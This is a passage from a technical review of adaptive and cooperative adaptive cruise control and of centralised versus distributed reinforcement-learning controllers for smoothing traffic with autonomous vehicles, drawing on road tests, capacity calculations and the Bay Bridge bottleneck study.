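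Other groups have also found instability in other cars. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test at the AstaZero track in Sweden in which five ACC cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and were clearly string unstable. In 2021, Ciuffo and colleagues reported instability in ten cars at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. Knoop and colleagues drove seven ACC cars as a platoon for almost 500 km on public roads and found that lines of more than three or four became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds oscillated. The one partial exception comes from Makridis and colleagues, who analyzed several such experiments and found that long time gaps promoted stability. This fits the slower growth of disturbances that Gunter and colleagues saw at long gap settings, although none of their cars became string stable.

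It is unclear whether newer cars do better. Korbmacher and colleagues' 2025 review describes "current" commercial systems, but the latest tests of commercial ACC it cites date from 2021, so those cars are now at least five years old. Manufacturers may have changed their software since, but the review doesn't show whether they have. It is also unsettled whether unstable ACC is worse than human drivers. Gunter and colleagues thought it might still amplify disturbances less than people do and left the comparison for later work, while Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that ACC often does worse.

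### Adding a radio to the same car

Comparing ACC and CACC on the same vehicle can show what the radio contributes. Milanés, Shladover and colleagues (2014) did this with four Infiniti M56 saloons in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations*. The cars' factory ACC measured the gap by lidar, a laser rangefinder. The researchers added short-range radio, satellite positioning and a computer that could replace the factory system's target speeds with its own. They could not alter the lower-level software, which controlled the throttle and brakes and limited acceleration to 0.1 g and braking to 0.28 g.

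Their controller resembles the one in the previous section, with two differences. The message from the car ahead carries its target speed instead of its commanded acceleration. Each car also corrects its position relative to the first car in the platoon, with weaker gains than for the car directly ahead, so the design depends on communication with the platoon leader. The driver could choose a time gap of 0.6, 0.9 or 1.1 s, compared with 1.1, 1.6 or 2.2 s for the factory ACC. The researchers chose 0.6 s based on estimates of the distance needed to avoid a crash in an emergency and on earlier trials of what ordinary drivers would accept.

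The main comparison took place on a public highway among other traffic. The first car went through a programmed series of speed changes between 25.5 and 29.5 m/s (92 and 106 km/h), each sharper than the last. The other three cars followed, once using ACC with a time gap of 1.1 s and once using CACC with a time gap of 0.6 s. Under ACC, the third and fourth cars overshot, and the fourth responded up to 15 seconds late. When the first car braked at 0.1 g at the end of the series, the fourth was still accelerating, and it later had to brake at 0.3 g. Under CACC, the fourth car braked more gently than the first, despite the shorter time gap.

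This result is stronger evidence because the factory system was a good one. According to Milanés and colleagues, its designers had paid serious attention to string stability, and it was more stable than some competitors. But the four cars were identical and had very powerful engines, the speed never fell below 90 km/h, and hardly any messages were lost. The test therefore confirms the theory under conditions close to its assumptions, but doesn't show how well CACC works in a traffic jam with a crowded radio channel.

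The researchers also tested a cut-in, where another car moves into the gap. For safety, they used the 1.1 s gap setting. The other car cut in only 0.42 s ahead of the follower. The follower's lidar detected it, and the follower braked at no more than 0.2 g, which the researchers considered comfortable, until it had restored its gap. When the other car moved out about 20 seconds later, the follower closed up smoothly behind its original leader.

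In a second comparison on the same cars, reported in *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, Milanés and Shladover (2014) programmed one Infiniti to follow the IDM, because simulation studies often use that formula to represent ACC. Behind a leader going through the same speed changes, the factory ACC kept a gap of 30 to 35 m and CACC kept 15 to 18 m. The IDM car's gap varied from 38 to 53 m, and it responded later than either. Its gap varied because the formula increases the gap as the car nears its desired speed. With a desired speed of 33.3 m/s and a time gap of 1.1 s, the equilibrium gap at 29.5 m/s is 52 m.

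So a simulation that uses the IDM for ACC does not represent any car on sale, yet some of the most hopeful forecasts came from such simulations. Korbmacher and colleagues cite one by Treiber and Helbing in which ACC on 20 per cent of cars removed almost all congestion. Milanés and Shladover instead built new models from the measured responses of the Infinitis and found that ACC could cause bigger jams than human drivers do, whereas CACC was likely to improve the flow.

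### Seven cars on a Dutch arterial road

The Infiniti tests show how CACC performs while a platoon stays together. Calvert and van Arem (2020), in *Cooperative adaptive cruise control and intelligent traffic signal interaction*, studied how long a platoon stays together when nobody else on the road is cooperating. They used seven Toyota Priuses with a CACC system based on Ploeg's work. The test road, the N205 near Schiphol airport, was about 12 km long and had five sets of traffic lights and speed limits of 70 to 100 km/h. Trained test drivers made 34 runs at different times of day over four working days in September 2018. The cars looked ordinary from outside, and the organisers kept the trial secret so that other drivers would behave naturally.

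In CACC mode, the cars kept a gap of 0.6 s plus 5 m, as the trial's safety rules required. If another vehicle cut in and broke the radio link to the car ahead, the follower switched to ACC with a gap of 0.8 s plus 5 m. The platoon then split into two, and the rear group could rejoin if it caught up.

| | Three-car platoons | Seven-car platoons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the followers spent in CACC | 76% | 52% |
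| Average time in CACC between interruptions | 122 s | 49 s |

Most interruptions came from other drivers cutting in, usually near the junctions. Drivers crossed the platoon to reach a turning lane before the lights, and often had to merge after them because the road narrowed back to two lanes. A longer platoon has more places to cut in. In one run, an early cut-in split the seven cars, the rear group missed a green light, and the two groups never rejoined. In another, one car from the rear group got through on green and caught up with the front group.

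While it was active, CACC worked well, keeping the cars closer together than their drivers did and with less variation in the gap. In ACC mode, the cars left longer gaps than the drivers did, and speed oscillations grew along the line. The test drivers reported that platooning in ACC did not feel safe, and some switched it off. In one run, a single follower reverted from CACC to ACC and its speed began to oscillate. The whole platoon then changed to ACC for safety, and the swings in speed grew until CACC came back on.

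The trial did not show any gain for overall traffic. Seven cars are too few to affect the flow on a busy road, and junctions limited the flow on the N205. Travel times were somewhat shorter than with manual driving when the lights could extend a green phase for the platoon, but the difference was not statistically significant. Calvert and van Arem point out that a test of traffic flow would need a far higher share of equipped cars. Platoons should last longer on a motorway, which has no traffic lights and fewer junctions, although aggressive lane changes by other drivers also made it hard for Knoop and colleagues to keep their ACC platoon together.

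### How the time gap sets capacity

The case for CACC as a cure for congestion rests mainly on the number of cars that fit through a lane. If every car is going at speed $v$ with time gap $T$, and $L$ is the length of a car plus its standstill gap, each car takes up $L+vT$ metres of road. The flow in vehicles per hour is then

$$q=\frac{3600\,v}{L+vT}.$$

At $v=30$ m/s, with $L=7$ m and a time gap of 1.4 s, each car takes up 49 m and the lane carries about 2,200 vehicles an hour. *Development and Evaluation of Selected Mobility Applications for VII* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2010) gives the same figure as the usual maximum for a motorway lane. With a time gap of 0.6 s, each car takes up 25 m and the flow rises to about 4,300. The longest factory setting on the Infinitis, 2.2 s, would give fewer than 1,500, so widespread ACC could reduce capacity if drivers chose long gaps. Adding the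 extra 5 m standstill gap from the Dutch trial, with cars 5 m long, would reduce the flow at 0.6 s from 4,300 to about 3,900.

Shladover and colleagues lent cars with both ACC and CACC to members of the public for their own journeys. The drivers divided fairly evenly between the long and short gap settings with ACC, but strongly preferred the shortest with CACC. Shladover, Lu and colleagues (2011) used the full results from 16 drivers for the simulations in a second report with the same title. In those results, the average CACC gap was 45 per cent of the average ACC gap. But the drivers tended to turn both systems off in dense traffic because neither could handle stop-and-go conditions, so the measured preference for short gaps applies to flowing traffic.

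When few cars have CACC, they rarely follow one another, so few of them can use a short gap. If a share $p$ of cars have CACC, only a share $p^2$ of all cars both have it and follow another car that does, and so can keep a 0.6 s gap. If everyone else keeps 1.4 s, the average car takes up $49-24p^2$ metres of road. If the cars without CACC carry a cheap transmitter that broadcasts their speed and position, any CACC car can follow any other car closely, and the average falls to $49-24p$ metres.

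| Share of cars with CACC | Flow per lane if the other cars have no radio | Flow per lane if the other cars broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 20% | 2,250 | 2,440 |
| 50% | 2,510 | 2,920 |
| 80% | 3,210 | 3,620 |
| 100% | 4,320 | 4,320 |

These figures are vehicles per hour in steady traffic, with no lane changes or disturbances. Full traffic simulations show the same pattern. Shladover, Su and Lu (2012) used the gaps that the 16 drivers had chosen and got 4,000 vehicles per lane per hour if all cars had CACC. This is probably lower than 4,320 because not every driver chose the shortest setting. They found that ACC was unlikely to change capacity much, and that CACC raised it greatly only when a moderate to high share of cars had it. If the other cars had transmitters, the gain appeared at a lower share. Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2020), in *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting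 an HOV Lane Into a Dedicated CACC Lane*, also describe the benefit as marginal when few cars have CACC, and propose giving those cars their own lane so that they follow one another.

*The impact of cooperative adaptive cruise control on traffic-flow characteristics* (Van Arem, Van Driel and Visser, 2006), an earlier simulation study, modelled a motorway that narrows from four lanes to three and found that CACC made the traffic there more stable. Such a bottleneck is a harder case than a steady lane because merging drivers need the gaps that CACC closes, as the cut-ins after the Dutch traffic lights showed.

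All these capacity figures come from calculation or simulation. The road tests measured the factors behind them: the gaps CACC can hold, the gaps drivers choose, and how braking passes down a line of four cars. They did not measure a lane carrying 4,000 vehicles an hour, which would have required filling the lane with equipped cars.

### How many cars have the radio?

Few cars had a suitable radio when most of these tests took place. Gunter and colleagues wrote in 2019 that cars on the market did not yet offer the connectivity CACC needs. In 2025, Korbmacher and colleagues still described CACC adoption as limited and expected widespread use to require substantial changes to infrastructure and regulation.

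Toyota and Volkswagen have been exceptions. In 2015, Toyota began selling a form of CACC in Japan as an option that receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio. Volkswagen launched the eighth-generation Golf in Europe in 2019 with short-range radio as standard, but for hazard warnings, not for following other cars. The Golf could at most lead a CACC car able to process its messages, like the broadcasting cars in the right-hand column of the table.

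The number of cars with such a radio in 2026 is uncertain, and neither the road tests nor the 2025 review gives a count. Even a reliable count would overstate the share of cars that can increase road capacity, because two cars can use a short gap only if one is directly behind the other in the same lane and their radios share a message format.

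## Why were many learned traffic controllers centralised, and why can that not simply be put on the road?

Learned traffic controllers tended to become centralised when researchers moved from one AV to several. Wu and colleagues wrote the software Flow to connect a traffic simulator to reinforcement-learning programs. In its 2021 version, the policy for a single AV used only what that car could sense, but when there were several AVs, one program received data on every car and commanded all the AVs.

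### One AV on a ring

The first experiment simulated Sugiyama's ring with 22 cars. One was an AV, and the other 21 followed the IDM with small random errors in their acceleration. The ring's length varied between 220 and 270 m in training, so that training covered both lighter and denser traffic. For the first 75 seconds the AV also followed the IDM, which gave a wave time to form. After that, the policy received three numbers (the AV's own speed, and the relative speed and position of the car ahead) and returned an acceleration. The reward rose with the average speed of all 22 cars and fell when the AV accelerated or braked hard. The smaller of the two networks tried had two hidden layers of three units each, with 28 adjustable weights in total.

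The IDM formula gives a close estimate of the best possible average speed. On a 260 m ring, each car has 11.82 m of road and is 5 m long, which leaves a gap of 6.82 m. The simulated drivers aimed for a gap of 2 m plus the distance they travel in one second, so without waves they would all drive at 4.82 m/s. The learned policies brought traffic close to the wave-free speed on every ring tested, including some shorter and longer than those used in training.

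Wu and colleagues compared the learned controllers with two hand-designed rules that Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, had developed for a real car. Both rules make the AV drive at roughly the average speed of the traffic. A gap opens when the car ahead speeds away from a jam and closes when that car reaches the next jam, so the AV can avoid most of the braking.

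FollowerStopper holds a desired speed $U$ unless the gap $s$ becomes too short. It compares the gap with three thresholds that lengthen with the closing speed $c$, which counts as zero when the car ahead is pulling away:

$$s_k=s_k^0+\frac{c^2}{2d_k},\qquad k=1,2,3.$$

The standstill values $s_k^0$ are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 m, and the braking rates $d_k$ are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s². If $u$ is the leader's speed or $U$, whichever is lower, the commanded speed is

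$$v_{\text{cmd}}=\begin{cases}0 & s\le s_1\\[2pt] u\,\dfrac{s-s_1}{s_2-s_1} & s_1<s\le s_2\\[6pt] u+(U-u)\,\dfrac{s-s_2}{s_3-s_2} & s_2<s\le s_3\\[6pt] U & s>s_3.\end{cases}$$

An AV closing at 3 m/s starts to slow at 15 m and gets the command to stop at 7.5 m. The rule cannot determine $U$, so someone has to supply it.

The second rule, PI with saturation, is a form of the proportional-integral controller common in industry. It estimates $U$ by averaging the AV's speed over the past 38 seconds, about one lap of the test track. It then adds as much as 1 m/s to this estimate as the gap grows from 7 to 30 m, so that the AV catches up. At short gaps, it follows the speed of the car ahead instead.

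In simulation, both rules did worse than the learned policies. On the 260 m ring, FollowerStopper removed the waves at a fixed speed of at most 4.15 m/s, 14 per cent below the best possible speed. PI with saturation did fairly well at that length, which its designers had tuned it for, but much worse in denser traffic. However, the learned policies left larger gaps, which would encourage other drivers to cut in on a road with several lanes.

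### The same rules among real drivers

Stern and colleagues tested the two rules on a 260 m track in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars. A computer set the speed of one car while a person steered it. The other drivers were told to close any gap that opened, so that they would not smooth the waves themselves. In each run, the rule took over after a wave had formed. In a third test, a trained driver tried to hold a set speed without automation.

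| Method | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| PI with saturation | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The spread is the standard deviation over all cars. The second figure in each cell comes from the best interval of a single run, so the table shows what each method can do but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so.

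FollowerStopper's result depended on the desired speed, which was supplied from outside the car. At 7.5 m/s the AV matched the traffic almost exactly. At 8 m/s it was slightly too fast and kept having to slow down, and a wave returned. PI with saturation needed no outside input, but a second wave formed while it was running and flow fell by 2.5 per cent. Stern and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the controller's use of more local information. Knowing a single number about the traffic as a whole therefore seems to have helped, although one run of each rule is too few to show how much.

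The simulated comparison is also in doubt, because FollowerStopper's shortfall may come partly from the simulated drivers. With 21 cars on 260 m, Flow's simulated drivers would travel at about 5.4 m/s in smooth traffic, whereas the real drivers on the track managed 7.5 m/s.

A ring is also an unusually easy place for one car to control traffic. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) points out that an AV can set the speed of every car on a single-lane ring, while on a straight road a slower AV falls behind the car ahead. *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) notes that on a small ring the AV's actions soon affect the cars in front of it as well. On a motorway its influence travels only backwards, so the near-perfect result with three local measurements may not carry over. There is some evidence from a real motorway, though.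 *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) found that one car with a hand-designed controller reduced speed oscillations on Interstate 24.

### Why several AVs got one policy

When Wu and colleagues simulated several AVs, they gave one policy the positions and speeds of all the cars, including human-driven ones, and had it command every AV. The network grew to three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. With 22 cars, 11 of them AVs, it has about 11,000 weights.

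| Simulated road | Cars | AVs | Gain in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane ring, 230 m | 22 | 3 | 4% |
| Single-lane ring, 230 m | 22 | 11 | 27% |
| Two-lane ring, 230 m | 44 | 6 | 6% |
| Figure eight with a crossing | 14 | 1 | 57% |
| Figure eight with a crossing | 14 | 14 | 150% |

Wu and colleagues describe these as gains over traffic without AVs. On the rings, however, the baseline seems to be smooth human traffic, not a jam, because the 6 per cent matches the difference between the 3.66 m/s they report for two lanes and the 3.45 m/s that their simulated drivers would reach with no wave. Their single-lane speeds, 3.70 and 4.44 m/s, are 7 and 29 per cent above 3.45 m/s, so the text and the table do not quite agree.

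Traffic on the single-lane ring ran faster because the AVs drove one behind another and left shorter gaps than the human drivers did. At 4.44 m/s, each of the 11 human drivers wants a gap of 6.44 m, which leaves an average gap of about 4.5 m for each AV. CACC achieves the same kind of gain with messages between neighbouring cars, so this result does not show that a central program is necessary.

A central controller is easier to justify on the figure eight, where two loops cross at a junction without traffic lights and human drivers queue. Cars that arrive at the right moments can cross without stopping, and a program that commands all 14 cars can arrange this directly. A joint policy can also help at a merge. If two AVs approach in similar conditions and each runs the same rule on its own, both may go or both may wait, whereas a joint policy can send one and hold the other.

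Joint control also makes learning simpler. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* that a car which learns separately treats the other cars as part of its surroundings. Because those cars are learning too, the surroundings keep changing, and a response that worked earlier may stop working. A joint policy has only one learner, so standard single-agent algorithms work unchanged. Vinitsky and colleagues, who trained separate AVs at a bottleneck, say that earlier work on such control was usually centralised.

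Researchers centralised these controllers as much for convenience as out of necessity. Wu and colleagues listed multi-agent learning as future work, and *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later used local observations on similar roads. In its bottleneck scenario, each AV received its own speed, its distance to the next merge, and data on the nearest cars behind it in the merging lane.

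### A fixed number of cars

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, which suits a closed ring but not an open road, where cars keep arriving and leaving.

Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation to Scaled City*, faced this problem when they transferred a joint policy from Flow to a model city at one twenty-fifth scale. Two AVs led short platoons into a roundabout, one from the west and one from the north. The western leader learned to slow down and let the northern platoon go first, which cut average travel time by about 5 per cent. Because the policy had two outputs, it could command only one AV from each entrance. Any other AVs joined a software queue and followed the IDM until their turn came. The researchers spaced the platoons so that each could leave before the next arrived.

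*Stochastic Graph Neural Network-based Value Decomposition for MARL in Internet of Vehicles* (2023) used 13 slots for AVs in a simulated motorway merge. It filled empty slots with zeros and treated any surplus AVs as human-driven. Another option is to describe each stretch of road by averages instead of listing its cars, although *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023) calls such inputs difficult to design. All these methods work in simulation or on a small scale, but the slots leave surplus AVs unused, and the averages handle a changing number of cars only in the inputs.

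The number of possible joint actions is harder to limit. If each AV can only brake, hold its speed or accelerate, 11 AVs have 177,147 combinations of actions and 100 AVs have about $5\times10^{47}$. Flow gives each AV its own output instead of listing every combination, so the network grows only in proportion to the fleet. But training still relies on one score for all the cars, and in a larger fleet it is harder to tell which car's action raised or lowered that score.

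Giving a controller data on more cars can slow its training, even when there is only one AV. On the ring, Wu and colleagues found that training took about 24 hours with data on every car and about 6 hours with local data. They suggest that local data made training faster because a smaller network needs fewer examples. With only one AV, their experiment did not involve the problem of several cars learning at once.

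Computing time on the road depends on the kind of controller. In *Distributed data-driven predictive control for cooperatively smoothing mixed traffic flow*, Wang, Lian and colleagues (2022) compared central and distributed versions of a controller that solves a new optimisation problem at every step. With 5 AVs among 15 cars, the central version took 1.27 seconds per decision, but a decision was due every 0.05 seconds. The distributed version took 0.017 seconds. The central version smoothed traffic better: its combined measure of speed errors, spacing errors and control effort was about 17 per cent lower. In *Decentralized Robust Data-driven Predictive Control for Smoothing Mixed Traffic Flow* (2024), a central controller with added protection against disturbances needed more than 1.5 seconds.

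A learned policy requires most of its computation during training. Once trained, a network with 11,000 weights runs in a tiny fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, so a large fleet is mainly an obstacle to training.

### Data on every car

In the model city, a camera system tracked every car to within a millimetre, and a mainframe computer used this data to control them all. No public road has a comparable tracking system. Sensors in the road can count cars and measure their speeds at fixed points, but most human-driven cars do not broadcast their positions. Wang, Lian and colleagues assumed in their simulations that every car was connected, though they say their method can be extended to traffic where only some cars are.

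Even with good measurements, a policy trained without random errors caused collisions in the model city, some of which led to pile-ups. A second policy, trained with errors in both its observations and its actions, did not drive dangerously. Jang, Remer and colleagues did not test the two kinds of error separately, and they ran only three trials with each policy. Their result still suggests that a central policy cannot rely on a simulator's perfect data.

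Smoothing traffic may not require data on every car; that need comes largely from the central design. *Mitigating Traffic Oscillations in Mixed Traffic Flow with Scalable Deep Koopman Predictive Control* (2025) tested a predictive controller with a communication range so short that each AV took account of only the first car behind it. The benefit shrank, but the remaining oscillations were acceptable at low penetration rates. On the Arizona track, FollowerStopper needed only one number from outside the car.

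### Delay

A central program also has to reach the cars in time. On a drive through San Francisco, *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2023) measured a median round trip of 68 milliseconds over a 5G network. For remote driving over 4G, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) found a median of 318 milliseconds between the operator's movement and the vehicle's, and 5G shortened this by only 10 to 20 milliseconds. The 318 milliseconds include the vehicle's own response, and the vehicle was parked, so the test did not measure how motion affects the connection. At 25 m/s, a car travels 1.7 m in 68 milliseconds and 8 m in 318. *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale* (2026) reports that delays are longer and more variable when the server is reached over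 the internet than when it is inside the mobile operator's network.

This delay of a third of a second matters little for damping waves, because it is less than 1 per cent of a 40-second oscillation. When Wang, Lian and colleagues delayed the messages between AVs by 0.2 seconds, the cost rose by only 0.65 per cent, although they expected much worse results with large delays or when cars were close to colliding. Emergency braking is too urgent to depend on a server, so a sensible division is for the server to send slowly changing targets and each car to control its own gap. The Speed Planner on Interstate 24 worked roughly this way.

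Delay also complicates learning. In theory, a policy can compensate for a fixed delay of $k$ steps if its input includes the last $k$ actions. But *CALF* (2026), a framework for training policies over imperfect networks, notes that the number of possible states then grows exponentially with $k$, and that a varying delay can require the full history. A central policy needs the last $k$ actions of every AV, so with 11 AVs and steps of 0.1 seconds, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 33 numbers to the input.

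Training with realistic delays helps. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), longer delays lowered performance and made training more erratic, but policies trained with the delays still learned stably. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) tested cooperative driving at a simulated junction with delays of up to 180 milliseconds and up to half the messages about vehicles' positions and motion lost. Losing more messages did not always do more harm, because the effect depended on how many in a row went missing and how the cars moved in the meantime. Messages about the AVs' intentions still got through, so the test did not cover a complete loss of contact.

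### Failure and authority

A failure of a central server or its network disables the controllers of all the AVs at once, whereas a failure of one car's own computer disables only that car's controller. On the Arizona track, the wave returned after FollowerStopper was switched off, so traffic would lose the benefit of the controllers even if they shut down safely.

Each car needs its own controller that can take over immediately if the shutdown is to be safe. Wang, Lian and colleagues likewise rely on automatic emergency braking in each car when a collision is close. The takeover could disturb traffic, because AVs that had been holding large gaps might all start to close them at once, and ordinary ACC would then amplify the resulting speed changes. The experiments with central policies did not include such an outage, so the size of this effect is unknown.

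In the experiments, one research team also controlled all the AVs, so the question of who may command them did not arise. On a public road, a central program would need access to the engines and brakes of cars from competing manufacturers. These cars would respond differently to the same command, as the petrol and diesel cars in the Tegel tests did. The program would therefore have to account for each model's response or leave that part of the control to the car.

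Manufacturers would also have to agree on what data to share. Wu and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which sensors manufacturers would choose and what regulators would require. A distributed design requires less data sharing. In the one by Wang, Lian and colleagues, each AV keeps its recorded traffic data and exchanges only short lists of numbers with the nearest AVs ahead and behind.

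## How can a learned policy be made to run on each car alone?

A policy can run on a single car if it uses only information that the car can measure or receive. Training is the hard part because each car must act on partial information about the road, but the cars must improve traffic together.

### Training one car and copying it

The simplest method is to train one AV and install its network on all of them. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) did this for Interstate 24. In the simulator, the lead car replayed a recorded motorway trip, followed by one AV and 24 simulated human drivers. In tests with eight AVs spaced 25 cars apart, all running copies of the network, each successive AV smoothed the traffic a little more, although training had included only one AV.

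Even with one AV, training can use data that the car will lack on the road. Lichtlé and colleagues gave the critic the distance the simulated cars had driven, the fuel they had burned, which recording was playing and how much of it was left. These data helped the critic predict the reward more accurately. The policy never received them, so it could run without them.

*DriveZero* (2026), a study of general driving, tested whether it matters that the car never meets copies of itself during training. It trained a second version with up to ten of the surrounding cars running the same policy. That version's average score was about the same, despite twice as many training updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Distributed MPC for Fuel-Efficient Platoon Control* (2026) deliberately avoids training the cars together. It trains one car to follow another and then gives the same network to every identical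 car in the platoon.

This shortcut fails where a single car has little effect on traffic. One AV that holds back before a crowded bottleneck barely changes the inflow, so if it were trained alone, it would learn that waiting is useless. The flow improves only when many AVs wait, so they have to learn to do this together.

### Why learning together is harder

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with two AVs at a merge, each of which can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, traffic flows and each receives a reward of 2. If both go, the merge jams and each receives 1. If both wait, nobody gets through and each receives 0.

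If the other car goes with probability $p$, going earns $p+2(1-p)=2-p$ on average and waiting earns $2p$, so going is better only if $p$ is below two thirds. The other car is learning too, so $p$ keeps changing, and the better choice can change during training.

Independent learners, which each use an ordinary single-car algorithm, do not account for this problem. Many such algorithms make it worse by reusing saved experience. Experience from a time when the other car nearly always waited trains a car to go, even if the other car now nearly always goes.

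A shared reward is also as hard to divide among the cars as it was for a central policy. If the total is the sum of $N$ similar and independent contributions, each car accounts for only $1/N$ of the total's variation. With 200 cars, that is half a per cent, and the rest is noise for that car's learning. Hua and colleagues describe a related failure in which some agents become "lazy", contributing little while still collecting the team's reward. Learning is harder still because a change in speed can take hundreds of time steps to affect the traffic. Jang and colleagues describe one remedy for this delay, splitting the policy in two. A "manager" network sets a target speed every so often and learns from the traffic's response, while a "worker" network gets an immediate reward for reaching the target.

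Parameter sharing reduces the amount of simulation needed for training, because when 200 cars run the same network, one simulation yields 200 cars' worth of experience. It also removes the fixed number of slots that limited the central policies, so cars can come and go freely. But if both cars at the merge have the same inputs, they go with the same probability $p$, and each earns $4p-3p^2$ on average, which is at most 4/3. They can reach the possible average of 2 only if something in their inputs, such as their lanes or waiting times, distinguishes them.

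### A critic that sees every car

A central critic is a direct way to deal with the moving target. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* describes MADDPG, a widely used method in which each car's critic receives the observations and actions of all the cars. At the merge, such a critic would learn four values, one for each combination of the two cars going or waiting. These values would stay correct however often either car's policy changed.

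The same critic can also help to assign credit. COMA, another method in Hua and colleagues' review, compares what happened with what would have happened on average if one car had acted differently and the others had not:

$$A_i=Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi(a_i'\mid o_i)\,Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_i',\dots,a_N).$$

Suppose each car was equally likely to go or wait, both went, and the team earned a reward of 1. If the first car had chosen again while the second still went, the average reward would have been $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot2=1.5$. The first car's credit is therefore $1-1.5=-0.5$, so it becomes less likely to go, even though the reward was positive.

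Other methods split the team's value into one part for each car. VDN adds the parts, while QMIX requires only that the total never falls when one part rises. Neither form fits the merge exactly, because going is a car's better choice if the other car waits but its worse choice if the other car goes. Later variants relax these restrictions.

*Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that MAPPO, a popular method with a central critic, still had several limitations in mixed traffic. The paper's changes to the method include a reward that gives extra weight to the most difficult encounters between cars, which an average over the whole fleet can hide.

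### The Bay Bridge study

Vinitsky and colleagues trained independent learners with one shared network, without any of these critics, on a simplified model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. The real bridge narrows from 15 lanes to 8 and then 5 after its toll plaza. The model, built with Flow, narrows from four lanes to two and then one. The outflow matches the inflow up to about 2,300 vehicles an hour. Above 2,500, a jam almost always forms and the outflow falls to about 1,550. The jam persists until the inflow has been low for a long time.

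Each AV chose an acceleration every 2.5 seconds, but the choice took effect only on the stretch just before the bottleneck, where the AV could stop and hold back the cars behind it. At each step, every AV received the same reward, which was the number of vehicles that had just left the road divided by 50. An AV that entered the bottleneck waited more than 20 steps, or 50 seconds, for any reward from that decision.

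The training algorithm was TD3, which normally trains a single agent. It learns a function $Q(o,a)$ that predicts the total future reward for taking action $a$ after observation $o$. After each step with reward $r$ and new observation $o'$, it moves the prediction towards

$$r+\gamma\,\min_{k=1,2}Q_k\bigl(o',\,\mu(o')+\varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise. TD3 trains two such functions and uses the lower prediction, which guards against overoptimism. It then adjusts the policy, less often, towards actions with a higher $Q$. Vinitsky and colleagues expected trouble from out-of-date samples and were surprised that the method worked.

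All three sets of inputs in the comparison included the number of vehicles in the bottleneck, which would have to come from road sensors or cameras. The smallest set added little more than the car's own speed, position and waiting time, the speed of the car ahead, and the gap to it. The second also had average speeds on three stretches of road. The third combined those road data with radar readings of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each lane.

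| Share of AVs | Smallest set | Smallest set + road speeds | Radar + road data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 | 1,813 | 1,817 |
| 10% | 1,829 | 1,863 | 1,888 |
| 20% | 1,811 | 1,897 | 1,980 |
| 40% | 1,878 | 1,910 | 2,034 |

The figures are vehicles leaving per hour at an inflow of 3,500. The paper's headline gains are 20 per cent with 5 per cent AVs and 33 per cent with 40 per cent AVs. The gains calculated from the table, against the baseline of 1,550, are slightly smaller, at 17 and 31 per cent. With 5 per cent AVs, the differences between the inputs are far smaller than the variation between runs. Richer inputs began to help only when there were more AVs to act on them.

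The modelled bottleneck is harsher than most real ones. Its outflow drops by about a third when traffic breaks down, compared with the typical 20 per cent that Treiber and colleagues give, so the AVs had more to recover. Each result also comes from the best of 35 training runs, which is a reasonable way to choose a network to install but gives little evidence of how reliably the method works. At 10 per cent AVs, most runs reached a good policy. At 40 per cent, the reward swung wildly during training, which the researchers attributed to all the cars learning at once. They suggested a central critic as a remedy but did not test one.

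### Against a traffic light and a hand-written rule

The first baseline was ALINEA, an established method for controlling the traffic lights that meter a road's inflow. It counts the vehicles in the bottleneck and adjusts the permitted inflow $q$ every 30 seconds:

$$q_{\text{new}}=q+K\,(n_{\text{crit}}-\hat n).$$

Here $\hat n$ is the recent average count, $n_{\text{crit}}$ is the target and $K$ sets the strength of the correction. The lights then stay red for as long as needed to produce this inflow. With 40 per cent AVs and the most complete data, the learned policy performed as well as the traffic light.

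The second baseline used the same formula to decide how long each AV should wait before entering. It did worse than the learned policies, even with 40 per cent AVs and after extensive tuning. An AV controls inflow less precisely than a traffic light does. Each green phase admits two vehicles per lane, but at a penetration rate of 5 per cent, an average of 19 human drivers follow each AV in. The rule can therefore avoid a jam only by keeping the average inflow well below what the bottleneck could carry.

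The right waiting time therefore depends on the penetration rate, and a policy trained at 10 per cent did much worse at 40 per cent than one trained at 40. Vinitsky and colleagues instead trained a policy with a new rate between 5 and 40 per cent drawn for each simulation. With the fullest data, it let through about 1,850 vehicles an hour across that range. It performed somewhat worse at high rates, but a car running it doesn't need to know how many other AVs are on the road.

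### Own sensors only, and no lane changes

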